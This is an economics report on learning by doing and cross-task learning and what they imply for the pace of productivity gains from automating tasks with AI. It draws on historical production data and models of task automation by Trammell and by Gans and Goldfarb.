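# Learning by doing, learning across tasks, and the pace of productivity gains from automation

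## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Learning by doing means becoming more productive at a task by performing it. Automation means that a machine performs a task that a person used to perform. When a machine takes over a task, the person stops learning from it, and the machine, or the people who build and run it, may start to.

Economists have taken a new interest in that meeting because AI systems do many tasks well, yet measured productivity has moved little. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper of the US Federal Reserve Board, describe models that complete longer and longer software tasks, but judge that the effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far. Much of the apparent recent growth may reflect a busy economy. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*,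 reports a headline rate of 1.8% for late 2025, but 0.2% after adjusting for the business cycle. Gao (2026), in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% of the executives had noticed no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Part of the explanation is that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues point out. The executives in the survey who used it themselves did so for about an hour and a half a week on average. But light use cannot be the whole explanation, because firms that found large and easy savings would presumably use the technology more. Learning offers two further explanations, one involving a loss from automation and the other a gain. People who do a task often get better at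 neighbouring tasks too, so automating it takes away useful practice, and no one records that loss in the accounts. Automation also creates useful experience, because a machine at work generates data and exposes faults, and its owners can use both to automate the next task more cheaply.

Three learners are involved, and they may learn at different rates. The worker learns by doing the work and stops learning from it when the work goes elsewhere. The machine may improve if someone collects the data its use generates and trains it on them. The firm has to learn how to use the machine, which can mean redesigning jobs and retraining people, and this may take longer than building the machine did. A firm could be learning quickly how to use AI while its junior staff learn less than their predecessors did.

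"Faster" can also refer to when the first gains appear, how quickly they grow, or how large they become. Suppose one technology raises output per hour by 1% a year for three years and then stops adding to it. Another adds nothing for four years and then 5% a year for the next four. The second technology's gains start later, but they grow more quickly and end up far larger, so it would be odd to call it simply slower. Statements about AI often mix these meanings. In Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, the economist Tyler Cowen predicts a much slower growth take-off than the power of the models would indicate, then adds that it may still come all at once. The first remark is about when the gains start, and the second is about how quickly they grow.

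### The learning curve

The usual way to describe learning by doing is a curve of cost against experience. Let Q be the number of units that a producer has made since it began, c1 the cost of the first unit and c(Q) the cost of the latest one. Then

c(Q) = c1 · Q^(−b)

where b is a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b) wherever on the curve the producer stands, so each doubling cuts cost by the same percentage. That percentage is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20% (b is then about 0.32), a producer whose first unit costs 100 makes the second for 80, the fourth for 64 and the eighth for 51.2.

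Each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by the same percentage, but it takes more units than the last and saves less. The first doubling takes one extra unit and saves 20. By the thousandth unit the cost has fallen to about 10.8, and the next doubling takes another thousand units and saves about 2.2. A learning rate of 20% can mean quick progress or hardly any, depending on how fast cumulative output grows. If a plant makes the same number of units every month, each doubling takes longer than the last, so cost falls more and more slowly. If output instead grows by 10% a year, cumulative output eventually grows at that rate too, and cost keeps falling by about 3% a year.

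The formula is called Wright's law, after T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 Wright plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence and got a falling curve that became a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the formula implies. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright had little data, fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Wright thought costs fell because workmen became more proficient and fewer changes confused them. Larger numbers also spread the setup time for machines and fixtures over more airplanes, and better tooling let the factory use less-skilled labour.

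That list covers more than learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's paper and finds that only one is unambiguously learning by the organisation. The others fit equally well with ordinary economies of scale, where a plant has low costs because it is producing a lot now, whatever it produced before. Mishina makes a similar point using Adam Smith, who credited the division of labour with greater dexterity, less time lost between operations, and the invention of machines. Wright's causes match these almost one for one. The invention of machines makes it hard to separate learning from automation, since better tooling already helped push the original learning curve down.

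The formula also doesn't specify who learns. It relates cost to cumulative output, and economists have interpreted that relationship in different ways. On one reading that Mishina describes, cumulative output measures how much practice workers on the line have had. On another, it measures the feedback that engineers have received from the shop floor and use to make the product easier to build. The difference may not matter much for a factory that isn't installing machines, but it matters a great deal for automation. If the skill belongs to the workers, it is lost when they are replaced, whereas much of it survives if it is part of the process design.

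Falling costs can also raise output, because a cheaper product sells better. This makes it harder to tell whether the curve shows that producing more lowers costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that governments have often assumed it does, and have used it to justify supporting an industry until it becomes competitive.

### What Arrow added

Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on learning by doing. In growth models of the 1950s, technology improved over time for reasons outside the model. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971), Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that no government could act on them, whatever their use in forecasting. He instead tied knowledge to something people do.

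Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn from solving new problems and not from repeating old ones. Arrow also drew on Wright's rule that the labour needed for the Nth airframe falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), which means it falls by about 21% each time cumulative output doubles. He measured experience by cumulative investment, because each new machine puts its users in a new situation. Another example of learning came from the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by close to 2% a year during fifteen years without new investment. The example is striking, but slightly odd for a theory that measures experience by investment in new machines.

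The rest of this report relies on two features of the model. Firms learn as a by-product of investing to produce, and other firms benefit from that learning without paying for it. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, writes the relation in a simplified form as A = K^λ, where K is the economy's total investment so far, A is a level of technology that all firms share, and λ is a learning parameter no greater than 1. With λ at one third, doubling K raises everyone's technology by about 26%. A single firm that buys a machine pays the full price but raises K only very slightly, and it gets only a small share of the benefit from the resulting rise in A. So firms left to themselves will tend to invest less than would be best for all of them together.

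The same reasoning applies to a decision to automate, but here it implies two opposing effects. A firm deciding whether to automate a task ignores what other firms would learn from its attempt, so it may automate too little. It also ignores the skills its workers would have gained from the task and taken to their next employer, so it may automate too much.

### Production as a set of tasks

The learning curve treats a product as one thing with one cost. To think about automation economists split production into tasks, each of which a firm can assign to a person or a machine. On a farm the tasks would be tilling the soil, planting the seed and so on. The tasks stay put while the ways of doing them change, in the case of tilling from hand tools to an ox and plough to a tractor steered by satellite. That example comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, whose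 version of the standard formula is

Y = Z · ( ∫ αi · Yi^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yi is the amount of task i done, αi is how much the task matters, and the integral adds up over all tasks. Z covers every other influence on productivity. The substitutability across tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1, so a firm can use more of whichever is cheaper, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcest task limits output. Jones and Tonetti take σ to be below 1 and call the tasks "weak links". Total output then stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited, as long as any others remain limited.

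Within a single task, by contrast, the model assumes that a machine can replace a person without friction, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. If machines improve gradually, the firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come afterwards, because productivity in the task then grows at the machine's rate, and machines have historically improved faster than people.

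A law office can illustrate how complements work. Suppose it has ten lawyers, five who draft contracts and five who check them, and together they produce ten contracts a day. Every contract must be checked before it leaves the office. If a machine can then draft any number of contracts but the five checkers work as before, the office still produces ten a day. A better drafting machine would not change this, because drafting is now so fast that only checking limits output.

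Few real tasks are such strict complements. The table below shows how total output changes from a starting value of 1 when a machine expands one of two equally important tasks and the other stays the same.

| Substitutability (σ) | First task doubled | First task ×10 | First task unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (strict complements) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
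| Very large (perfect substitutes) | 1.50 | 5.50 | no limit |

The effect of a doubling depends moderately on σ, while the effect of an enormous improvement depends almost entirely on it. This is one reason economists who agree about what AI can do may disagree widely about how it will affect growth.

### Adding up the savings

The law office can fix this by moving the five drafters to checking, which raises output to twenty contracts a day. Drafting was half of the office's labour cost, so making it free halves the cost of a contract, ignoring the price of the machine. Simple addition gives the same result. The total saving is each task's share of cost multiplied by the percentage saved on it, summed over all tasks. If tasks making up 10% of a firm's cost become 30% cheaper, the firm saves 3%. The additive benchmark is the assumption behind this sum, that automating a task saves its share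 of cost and leaves all other tasks unaffected.

Under the additive benchmark, the order in which tasks are automated matters only because tasks differ in size, and savings grow in proportion to automation. Gains are convex when they grow more than in proportion to the share of tasks automated, so that later steps add more than earlier ones. Suppose a job consists of ten equally costly tasks, and a machine can do each one 30% more cheaply. Under the additive benchmark, automating each task saves 3% of the original cost, and automating all ten saves 30%. On a convex path to the same total, the first five tasks might save 5% in all and the last five 25%. An economist who extrapolated in a straight line from the halfway point would forecast a total saving of 10%, a third of the true figure.

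Comparing costs is safer than comparing output per hour, because arithmetic alone makes output per hour curve upward, even when no one has learned anything. Halving the cost doubles what a given budget can produce, and halving it again doubles that amount, although the second cut is only half the size of the first.

Learning can produce a more substantial kind of convexity through cross-task learning, in which performing one task makes a person more productive at another. For example, programmers find it easier to debug code that they wrote themselves. Where cross-task learning is strong, the benchmark's assumption that other tasks are unaffected fails. In Trammell's model in *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in a closely related cluster has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining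 tasks then has a larger effect. If machines can also learn from one another's experience, Trammell expects automating two jobs to have more than twice the effect of automating one. In this account, both kinds of learning produce convexity, human learning by reducing the early gains and learning among machines by increasing the later ones.

The shape of the path alone, though, cannot establish that learning caused it. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a paper on tasks whose qualities multiply together, workers who hand over one task spend the freed time on the others and do those better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the next, and firms may have to adopt machines for several tasks at once even though the machines improve smoothly. This could also produce a long wait followed by a jump, although the model includes no learning. Small gains so far are equally consistent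 with the early part of a convex path and with a technology that will never deliver large gains. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence on whether people get worse at the tasks they keep and whether doing old tasks makes machines better at new ones.

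## What production data show about learning by doing

People who repeat a task usually get better at it. Psychologists have measured this for activities as different as rolling cigars and reading upside-down text, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, point out that under experimental conditions there is little doubt that repetition causes the improvement. Causation is harder to establish in factories, because nobody assigns a plant its output at random, and a plant that has made more units has usually also bought more machines and been in business longer.

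Reported gains range from a few percentage points for some activities that individuals carry out to a tenfold increase for group activities such as assembling airframes (Jovanovic 1995). Jovanovic also warns that much of this apparent learning is costly investment. When a firm introduces a new process, it trains the workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets the equipment running, all of which raises productivity for years afterwards. Workers are unlikely to have become ten times faster at manual tasks, so in the large cases most of the improvement must come from other sources.

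### Who kept the knowledge in a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed data from one assembly plant of a major carmaker, covering hundreds of separate processes along the production line as well as the productivity of the whole plant. Workers were an important channel for learning, but they did not retain most of the knowledge, which fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. What workers on one shift learned also reached workers on another.

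Suppose a worker reports that a door seal keeps slipping, and an engineer changes the clamp that holds it. From then on, everybody at that station fits the seal correctly, including someone who started that morning. This knowledge stays at the plant after the worker who noticed the problem leaves.

If other workplaces resemble this car plant, replacing a worker with a machine loses less knowledge than one might infer from the learning curve. But it also removes the person who would have noticed the next fault, such as a slipping seal. The plant would stay as productive as before but improve more slowly, unless the machine recorded its own faults and someone acted on the record. It is unclear how widely this finding applies. A car plant repeats the same tasks thousands of times and keeps careful records, whereas a lawyer may never share their sense of which clauses will cause trouble.

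### Why a fitted curve can exaggerate learning

Most estimates of learning come from data on cost and cumulative output, and a falling curve in such data can arise with no learning at all. The economist William Nordhaus showed why in 2014 with a small model, which Lafond and colleagues set out step by step. Let Z be cumulative output and suppose that unit cost depends on both experience and time:

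c = c0 · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

Here b is the true effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost would fall anyway, for instance because suppliers in other industries improve their products. Now suppose that the price equals the unit cost and that buyers respond to it. Demand, which the firm always meets, is

D = D0 · c^(−ε) · e^(dt)

where ε is the percentage rise in demand when the price falls by one per cent, and d is the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price.

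If output grows at a steady rate g, cumulative output eventually grows at g as well. Cost then falls at the rate a + bg. Output grows at d plus ε times the rate of the cost decline, so g = d + ε(a + bg), and solving the two equations together gives

g = (d + εa) / (1 − εb)

rate of cost decline = (a + bd) / (1 − εb)

An economist who plots cost against cumulative output on logarithmic scales measures the ratio of these two rates, (a + bd) / (d + εa), which equals the true b only if a is zero.

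Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Cost falls by 2% a year for other reasons, demand would grow by 4% a year at a constant price, and ε is 1. Output then grows by 6% a year, and the fitted exponent is one third rather than zero. That implies a learning rate of about 21%, the same as in the airframe rule that Arrow borrowed from Wright.

Even when price has no effect on demand (ε = 0), the fitted exponent is b + a/d, which is still too high. Correcting for this by including time as a separate variable works badly when output grows steadily. The logarithm of experience then rises in nearly a straight line over time, so the data contain almost no information about which of the two lowered the cost. Measuring experience by cumulative output makes this worse, because adding up past production smooths out the fluctuations that could have helped separate their effects. In studies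 of renewable energy, adding a time trend has sometimes sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience.

### What wartime production adds

An economist would therefore like to study an industry whose output varied widely for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production in the Second World War comes close. The United States made roughly two thirds of all the equipment that the two sides produced, and its orders depended on the fighting. The official criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but not by March 1942. The three criteria were then speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing the firms that needed the least new machinery.

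Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout. Cumulative output could explain this continued fall, but current output hardly could, because it had dropped.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets of this kind. The first covers hours of labour per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, including records from Ford's archives. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook. The third has contract prices for branches of the War Department. The table shows their estimates converted into learning rates, with and without a time trend. The trend represents improvement that came with time, regardless of how much a producer had made.

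| What the data measure | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience still matters after accounting for the passage of time, but it explains much less of the fall in cost. The difference between learning rates of 4% and 14% is large because the reductions compound. After ten doublings of experience, or about a thousand times the initial amount, a 4% learning rate reduces cost by a third and a 14% rate reduces it by almost four fifths.

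Labour hours probably give the higher figure for two reasons. Most of those series are for aircraft, whose production improved unusually fast. Installing machinery also reduces the hours needed per unit, even if nobody has learned anything, so hours exaggerate learning when a firm is automating. The labour data also show a time trend of more than 2% a month. Technology in general did not improve that fast, so the trend presumably includes new machinery and better management introduced as the war went on.

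The cost results are also less certain than the labour results. When Lafond and colleagues let each contract price series have its own trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. They had no product-level data on research spending, which may also have lowered costs. The split between experience and the trend also depends on their assumptions about how much each industry had produced before the war, though only implausible assumptions raised the trend's share above about 70%. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), still concludes that experience and outside progress contributed in roughly similar proportions.

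The products behind that average differed widely. Contract prices rose for the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing. American firms had been making clothes for a very long time, so the war added few doublings to their experience.

Shipbuilding data show that a fitted learning curve can include gains that had other causes. American yards built the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, in large numbers, and the hours needed to build one fell so quickly that economists used it for decades as a textbook case of learning. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to measure the yards' investment and the ships' quality, and adding the new capital figures changed the estimated rate of learning. Lafond and colleagues interpret most of the improvement as the result of more capital. Some of the rest came at the expense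 of quality.

Management seems to have mattered too. A 1945 study reviewed by Lafond and colleagues found that how fast costs fell varied more between yards than between types of vessel within a yard. Such large differences between yards building similar ships are hard to explain by practice alone.

Subtracting the gains from investment may slightly understate the importance of learning, because experience may have guided the investment. Shipbuilders, for example, may have known which cranes to buy because they had already built ships without them. A 2000 study of the chemical industry found that production experience was most closely linked to falling costs in products for which firms had also run research projects to improve the process. The study's explanation was that such research is more worthwhile for firms that have already produced a lot. Experience could then be a real cause of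 lower costs, but only for firms that spend money acting on it.

### Forgetting and the limits of practice

The simple learning curve has no way to go up. A plant that has made a thousand units keeps the benefit forever, even if it shuts for ten years. To allow for forgetting, economists replace cumulative output with a stock of experience that wears away:

E(t) = δ · E(t−1) + q(t)

In this formula, q is the current month's output and δ is the share of past experience that carries over from one month to the next. When δ equals 1, the formula gives the ordinary learning curve.

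Even mild forgetting changes the path of costs considerably. Suppose a plant makes 100 units a month and keeps 95% of its experience from one month to the next. Its stock of experience levels off at 2,000 units, because the 5% it loses each month then equals the 100 units it adds. Unit cost stops falling, even though cumulative output keeps rising. If the plant then halves production, its experience gradually falls towards 1,000 units. With a learning rate of 20%, its unit cost ends up 25% higher.

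Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed airliners is the best-known evidence that producers forget some of what they learn. Costs did not fall with cumulative production in the way the simple learning curve predicts, and a model in which experience depreciates fitted the data much better. However, Lafond and colleagues list it among the studies whose estimates became unstable when a time trend was added, so the exact speed of forgetting is open to doubt.

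Earlier researchers had reported rapid forgetting in shipyards too, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archival records to estimate much lower rates, possibly zero. The records allowed Thompson to account for changes in what each yard was building. This matters because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel needs more hours per ship, which looks like forgetting in cruder data. When Lafond and colleagues added forgetting to their wartime estimates, the fit improved only slightly.

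These results may differ because wartime shipyards were busy almost continuously for a few years and had little opportunity to forget, while an airliner can stay in production for more than a decade with large swings in orders. If so, forgetting depends on whether anyone is still doing the work. That would be worrying for automation, since a person whose task goes to a machine may stop practising it altogether, but neither the aircraft nor the ship data measure forgetting in that situation.

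Practice can also stop helping because nothing remains to learn. Alwyn Young built this into a growth model in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (1993), in which every technology has a finite potential that production experience gradually uses up. Suppose a product's unit cost starts at 100 and falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, but can never go below 40 with the current process. The producer reaches that floor at about the seventeenth unit, and after that, more production doesn't lower the cost. Further reductions require inventing a new process.

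In Young's model, invention also depends on learning. A new technology is often expensive to use at first, and whether inventing it is profitable depends on how much experience society has already accumulated, so invention stalls without learning. Learning in turn runs out unless new technologies are invented. In such an economy, productivity gains might come in waves, quickly after each new process is introduced and more slowly as it matures.

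The model doesn't specify how soon the floor arrives. At the Horndal ironworks, output per hour rose for fifteen years without new investment, which suggests that the floor can be a long way off. Even without a floor, progress along a steady learning curve slows so much over time that a producer may have difficulty telling a true limit from a very long wait for the next doubling of cumulative output.

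### How far experience carries between products and firms

If experience with one product helps with the next, a producer starts the new one partway down the learning curve, and costs fall fairly smoothly across generations. Otherwise, the producer starts at the top of the curve with each new product. Similarly, whether a latecomer has to repeat earlier firms' mistakes depends on how much of their knowledge spills over to it.

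Computer memory chips are useful for studying learning by doing because manufacturers replace one generation with the next every few years. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of DRAM, the working memory of a computer, from 1974 to 1992. Learning rates averaged 20%. Knowledge moved readily between firms, including firms in different countries, but it carried over from one generation to the next in only two of seven cases.

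Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about generations. Gruber studied EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off, and found pervasive learning between generations. Firms learned mainly from their own production but also significantly from rivals, and whether those rivals were domestic or foreign did not seem to matter much. Both studies support spillovers between firms, but they disagree on whether experience carries over to a new product. Since the two kinds of chip are closely related, this disagreement is a reason not to apply a single figure from chips to other products. The airliner data fall in between, as some of the experience from one Lockheed model carried over to the next and some was lost.

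Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, extended the wartime shipyard records to 57 types of ship. They concluded that spillovers may have added more to productivity than conventional learning did, but that the externalities from one yard to another were small. These findings are compatible because they measured the externalities with Spence's theta, which is the weight that another producer's output has in a firm's experience, relative to the firm's own output.

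Both can be true because small spillovers from many producers can add up to a large one. If twenty yards each build 100 ships and theta is 0.05, a ship built at another yard adds only a twentieth as much to a yard's experience as a ship it builds itself. But the other nineteen yards build 1,900 ships between them, which adds the equivalent of 95 ships to each yard's experience, almost as much as its own 100. Some of the spillovers that Thornton and Thompson examined were also between different types of ship in the same yard, so they didn't require learning from a competitor.

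The low theta makes the incentive problem in Arrow's model less worrying, because a yard that captures most of the benefit of its own learning has good reason to invest in it. The large total matters more for the spread of productivity gains, because an industry with many active producers could improve quickly even if each learns little from any one of the others.

### Learning from one task to another

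All of the evidence so far concerns people or plants that get better at making a product by making it or something similar. Fewer studies address the narrower question that partial automation raises, which is whether a person who stops doing one task gets worse at the remaining tasks.

In *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (2012), Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino analysed two and a half years of records from a Japanese bank where workers processed home loan applications in separate steps. Workers were more productive within a single day if they stuck to one kind of task, but over many days those with more varied experience did better. Part of this long-run advantage came from practice at switching between tasks, so not all of it came from understanding loans better.

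A manager who compared one day with another would conclude from this that workers should specialise, and would miss the drawback. Automation could mislead managers in the same way. If a machine takes over some of the steps, the worker concentrates on the rest and gets through them faster that week, but the loss from narrower experience only appears later.

Workers also carry skills from one job to another. In *How General Is Human Capital?* (2010), Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg compared occupations in Germany by the tasks they involve. Workers who changed occupation tended to move to one with similar tasks, and task-specific skills accounted for up to 52% of individual wage growth. This is good evidence that much of what people learn is tied to the task rather than to the employer or job title. It is weaker evidence of learning across tasks, because someone who uses the same skill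 under a new title is still, in a sense, practising the same task. Workers' tendency to move to similar occupations also suggests that skills lose value as the tasks become less alike.

*How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?* (Liu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect in complex work. It covers 64,400 teams that worked on public software projects from 2017 to 2023 on GitHub, where developers store code and work on it together. Liu used the names of about 35 million files to sort the work into ten types of task, such as building the part of a program that users see or managing its data. For each month, Liu then recorded which team members had written, reviewed or commented on each type of file.

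Liu used this to calculate an index of specialisation, which is the distance between the team's actual division of work and a perfectly even one, divided by the distance between the most specialised division possible and the even one. For example, in a team of two people with two equally large tasks, the index is 0 if each person does half of each task, 0.5 if each does three quarters of one task and a quarter of the other, and 1 if each does one whole task.

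More specialised teams produced less code. Liu compared months within the same team, allowing for its members and mix of tasks, and found that a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with about 24% fewer lines of code. It also went with about 2% fewer stars, which users give to projects they like and which Liu uses to measure quality. Problems reported by users took 51 days to resolve on average, and the same rise in the index added about a day. But a slightly larger share of the code that specialised teams submitted was accepted. Perhaps people who do one thing become better at it, although Liu also considers the possibility that their colleagues no longer know enough about the code to reject it.

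These are correlations, and a team might reorganise its work because it is already in trouble. Liu therefore looked at teams that began to use automatic assignment, a feature that can distribute reviews and other tasks at random among members. Liu matched 3,864 of these teams with teams that never adopted the feature but were similar in size, number of task types and output over the previous five months. After adoption, output quantity rose by 21% and output quality by 4% relative to the comparison teams. Members also wrote 13% more comments to one another. The acceptance rate fell by about one percentage point, and the time needed to solve users' problems did not change significantly.

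There is reason to doubt that the 21% gain came from spreading tasks more evenly, because the index of specialisation fell by only about 0.01. In the team of two, that is like moving from a 75–25 split to a 74.5–25.5 split. Liu's correlations imply that such a small change should go with about 1% more code, and the measured gain is more than twenty times as large.

The way Liu detected adoption may help explain the gap. Liu counted a team as an adopter when certain configuration files first appeared in its project, but some of those files have nothing to do with random assignment. One belongs to Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project relies on. Another makes code merge automatically once it has passed review. A third sends every change in a given part of the code to the people listed as responsible for it, which could easily make a team more specialised. Teams that add such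 files may be modernising their whole way of working or preparing for a busy period, and either could raise output. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure, as Liu acknowledges, because a better programmer may need fewer of them.

The correlations still show a consistent pattern, which could come from cross-task learning or from better communication between colleagues. The setting probably matters too. Liu notes that earlier researchers have generally found that specialisation improves performance in routine work, such as running a till or working in a salon. But at the Japanese bank, variety helped in the long run even though the work was repetitive.

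Economists have much more evidence about learning on a task than about learning between tasks. Practice and the investment that accompanies it lower costs by 4% to 20% for each doubling of cumulative output in most of the estimates above. The estimates tend to be lower when researchers measured total cost and controlled for time. The gains from experience can fade when production slows, though they barely did in the shipyards, and they carry over more reliably between firms than between product generations. None of these studies followed workers after a machine took over part of their job, so any estimate of the loss that partial automation might cause has to come from theory or newer evidence.

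## Why automating part of a job may save little

A saving can be small because the automated task was a small part of the work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where one operator ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered cables by hand and inspected the finished motors. A robot took over the soldering, which had taken more than half of the time at that stage, and the stage could then handle 81% to 99% more motors. But each motor needs about 3,197 seconds of work from start to finish, and the robot saved roughly 150 seconds. The estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

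The additive benchmark fits this case well, because the operator's other work apparently stayed the same. In a trial of just over five hours, the operator caught two faulty cable insertions out of 324 during routine inspection, and each took about 47 seconds to repair. But the trial was too short to show whether an inspector who no longer solders gets worse at recognising bad soldering. If that happened, the robot would save less than 5%.

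### Coding without learning the code

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the observation that firms usually hire people for whole jobs rather than for single tasks. A possible reason is cross-task learning, in which doing one task makes a worker better at others. Dividing the tasks among several people, or giving one task to a machine, would waste some of that learning.

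In Trammell's example, which appeared on Marginal Revolution, a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it (finding and fixing its errors). Suppose each half lasts four hours and an AI system can write equally good code at no cost. The programmer still has to debug the code, but may do so more slowly because it is unfamiliar. If φ is the programmer's speed debugging the AI's code as a fraction of their speed debugging their own code, debugging takes 4/φ hours.

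The table also shows what happens when a later AI system does the debugging at no cost.

| φ | Hours of debugging if AI writes the code | Hours saved by automating coding | Further hours saved by automating debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The two systems together always save eight hours. The two tasks originally took equally long, but when φ is 0.75, the second system appears twice as valuable as the first because it also removes the extra debugging that the first caused.

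When φ is below 0.5, the programmer does better to keep writing code by hand, even though the firm owns an AI system that codes perfectly. Leaving the system idle is the cheapest choice until it can also debug, though an outsider might attribute the disuse to the programmer's stubbornness or the firm's slowness.

The time saved depends largely on which task is automated first. If AI could debug but not write code, the programmer would still write it in four hours, and automation would immediately save the full four hours of debugging. That assumes debugging doesn't teach people to write better code, which it probably does to some extent. Even so, the loss is largest when a machine takes over the task that people learn most from.

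The programmer could also write only part of the code. Suppose that writing the most intricate quarter takes an hour and teaches the programmer enough to debug the whole program at 80% of normal speed. The job then takes six hours, compared with eight when φ is 0.5 and the programmer writes no code. Trammell's model allows for this compromise.

### Why the first tasks are the most vulnerable

The same reasoning applies to jobs with more than two tasks. If machines take over a share s of the hours at no cost, and the worker does the rest at a fraction φ of their former speed, the remaining work takes (1 − s)/φ of the time the whole job used to take. Automation saves time only if φ is greater than 1 − s. A machine that takes over a tenth of a job saves no time unless the worker keeps more than 90% of their speed at everything else. If machines take over nine tenths, automation still saves time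 even when the worker becomes almost ten times slower at the remaining tenth.

The next table applies this to a job with ten equally long tasks. In the middle column, the worker's speed at the remaining tasks drops by 20% as soon as machines take over any task. In the last column, it drops by five percentage points with each task machines take over.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Saving with no loss of speed | Saving with an immediate 20% loss | Saving with a gradual loss |
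|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In both of the last two columns, automating later tasks saves more time than automating earlier ones. If people lose speed gradually, the first task saves 5% of the time and the tenth saves 18%. There is a long wait with no gain only if they lose speed abruptly. Nobody has measured how φ changes as machines take over one task after another in a real job, so it isn't clear which column is more realistic.

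Trammell then extends the argument to machines that learn by doing. A programmer who writes billing software would benefit from a few years as an accountant, but most people don't have time for both careers. A machine might do both jobs and use what it learns in each to improve at the other. Suppose each job takes eight hours of labour, and a machine with experience of only one job does it for the equivalent of five hours' pay, saving three hours' pay. If experience of both jobs lowers the machine's cost to four hours' pay for each, automating both saves eight hours' pay, more than twice the saving from automating one.

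This second source of convexity exists only if experience in one job is useful in the other. If the accountant and the programmer work for different firms, Arrow's incentive problem also arises.

### When the freed time improves the rest

In Trammell's example, a programmer who has AI write their code gains four hours a day, but slower debugging uses up some or all of that time. If the AI's code were as easy to debug as their own, the programmer could use the extra time to debug it more thoroughly.

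Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb examine this possibility in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and to an earlier model by the economist Michael Kremer in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so doubling the quality of any one task doubles output, and complete failure at any one task reduces it to zero.

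*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, goes through the model step by step. A worker has h hours for n tasks and divides them equally. The quality of each task is a · h/n, where a is the worker's productivity, and output is

Y = (a · h/n)^n

If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

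Y = θ^k · (a · h/(n − k))^(n−k)

If the worker keeps at least one task, output rises when the machines are as good as the worker was, and it can rise even when they are worse. In a job with two tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on the remaining task and double its quality. Automation then raises output if the machine is more than half as good as the worker was at the automated task.

The figure of one half also appears in the coding example for a similar reason. Someone with twice as much time for a task can be half as productive per hour and still produce the same amount. Gans and Goldfarb's model keeps hourly productivity constant, so the extra time raises output, whereas in Trammell's model productivity falls because the worker has lost useful practice. A real programmer may both gain time and lose practice, and whether the product gets better or worse depends on which effect is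 larger.

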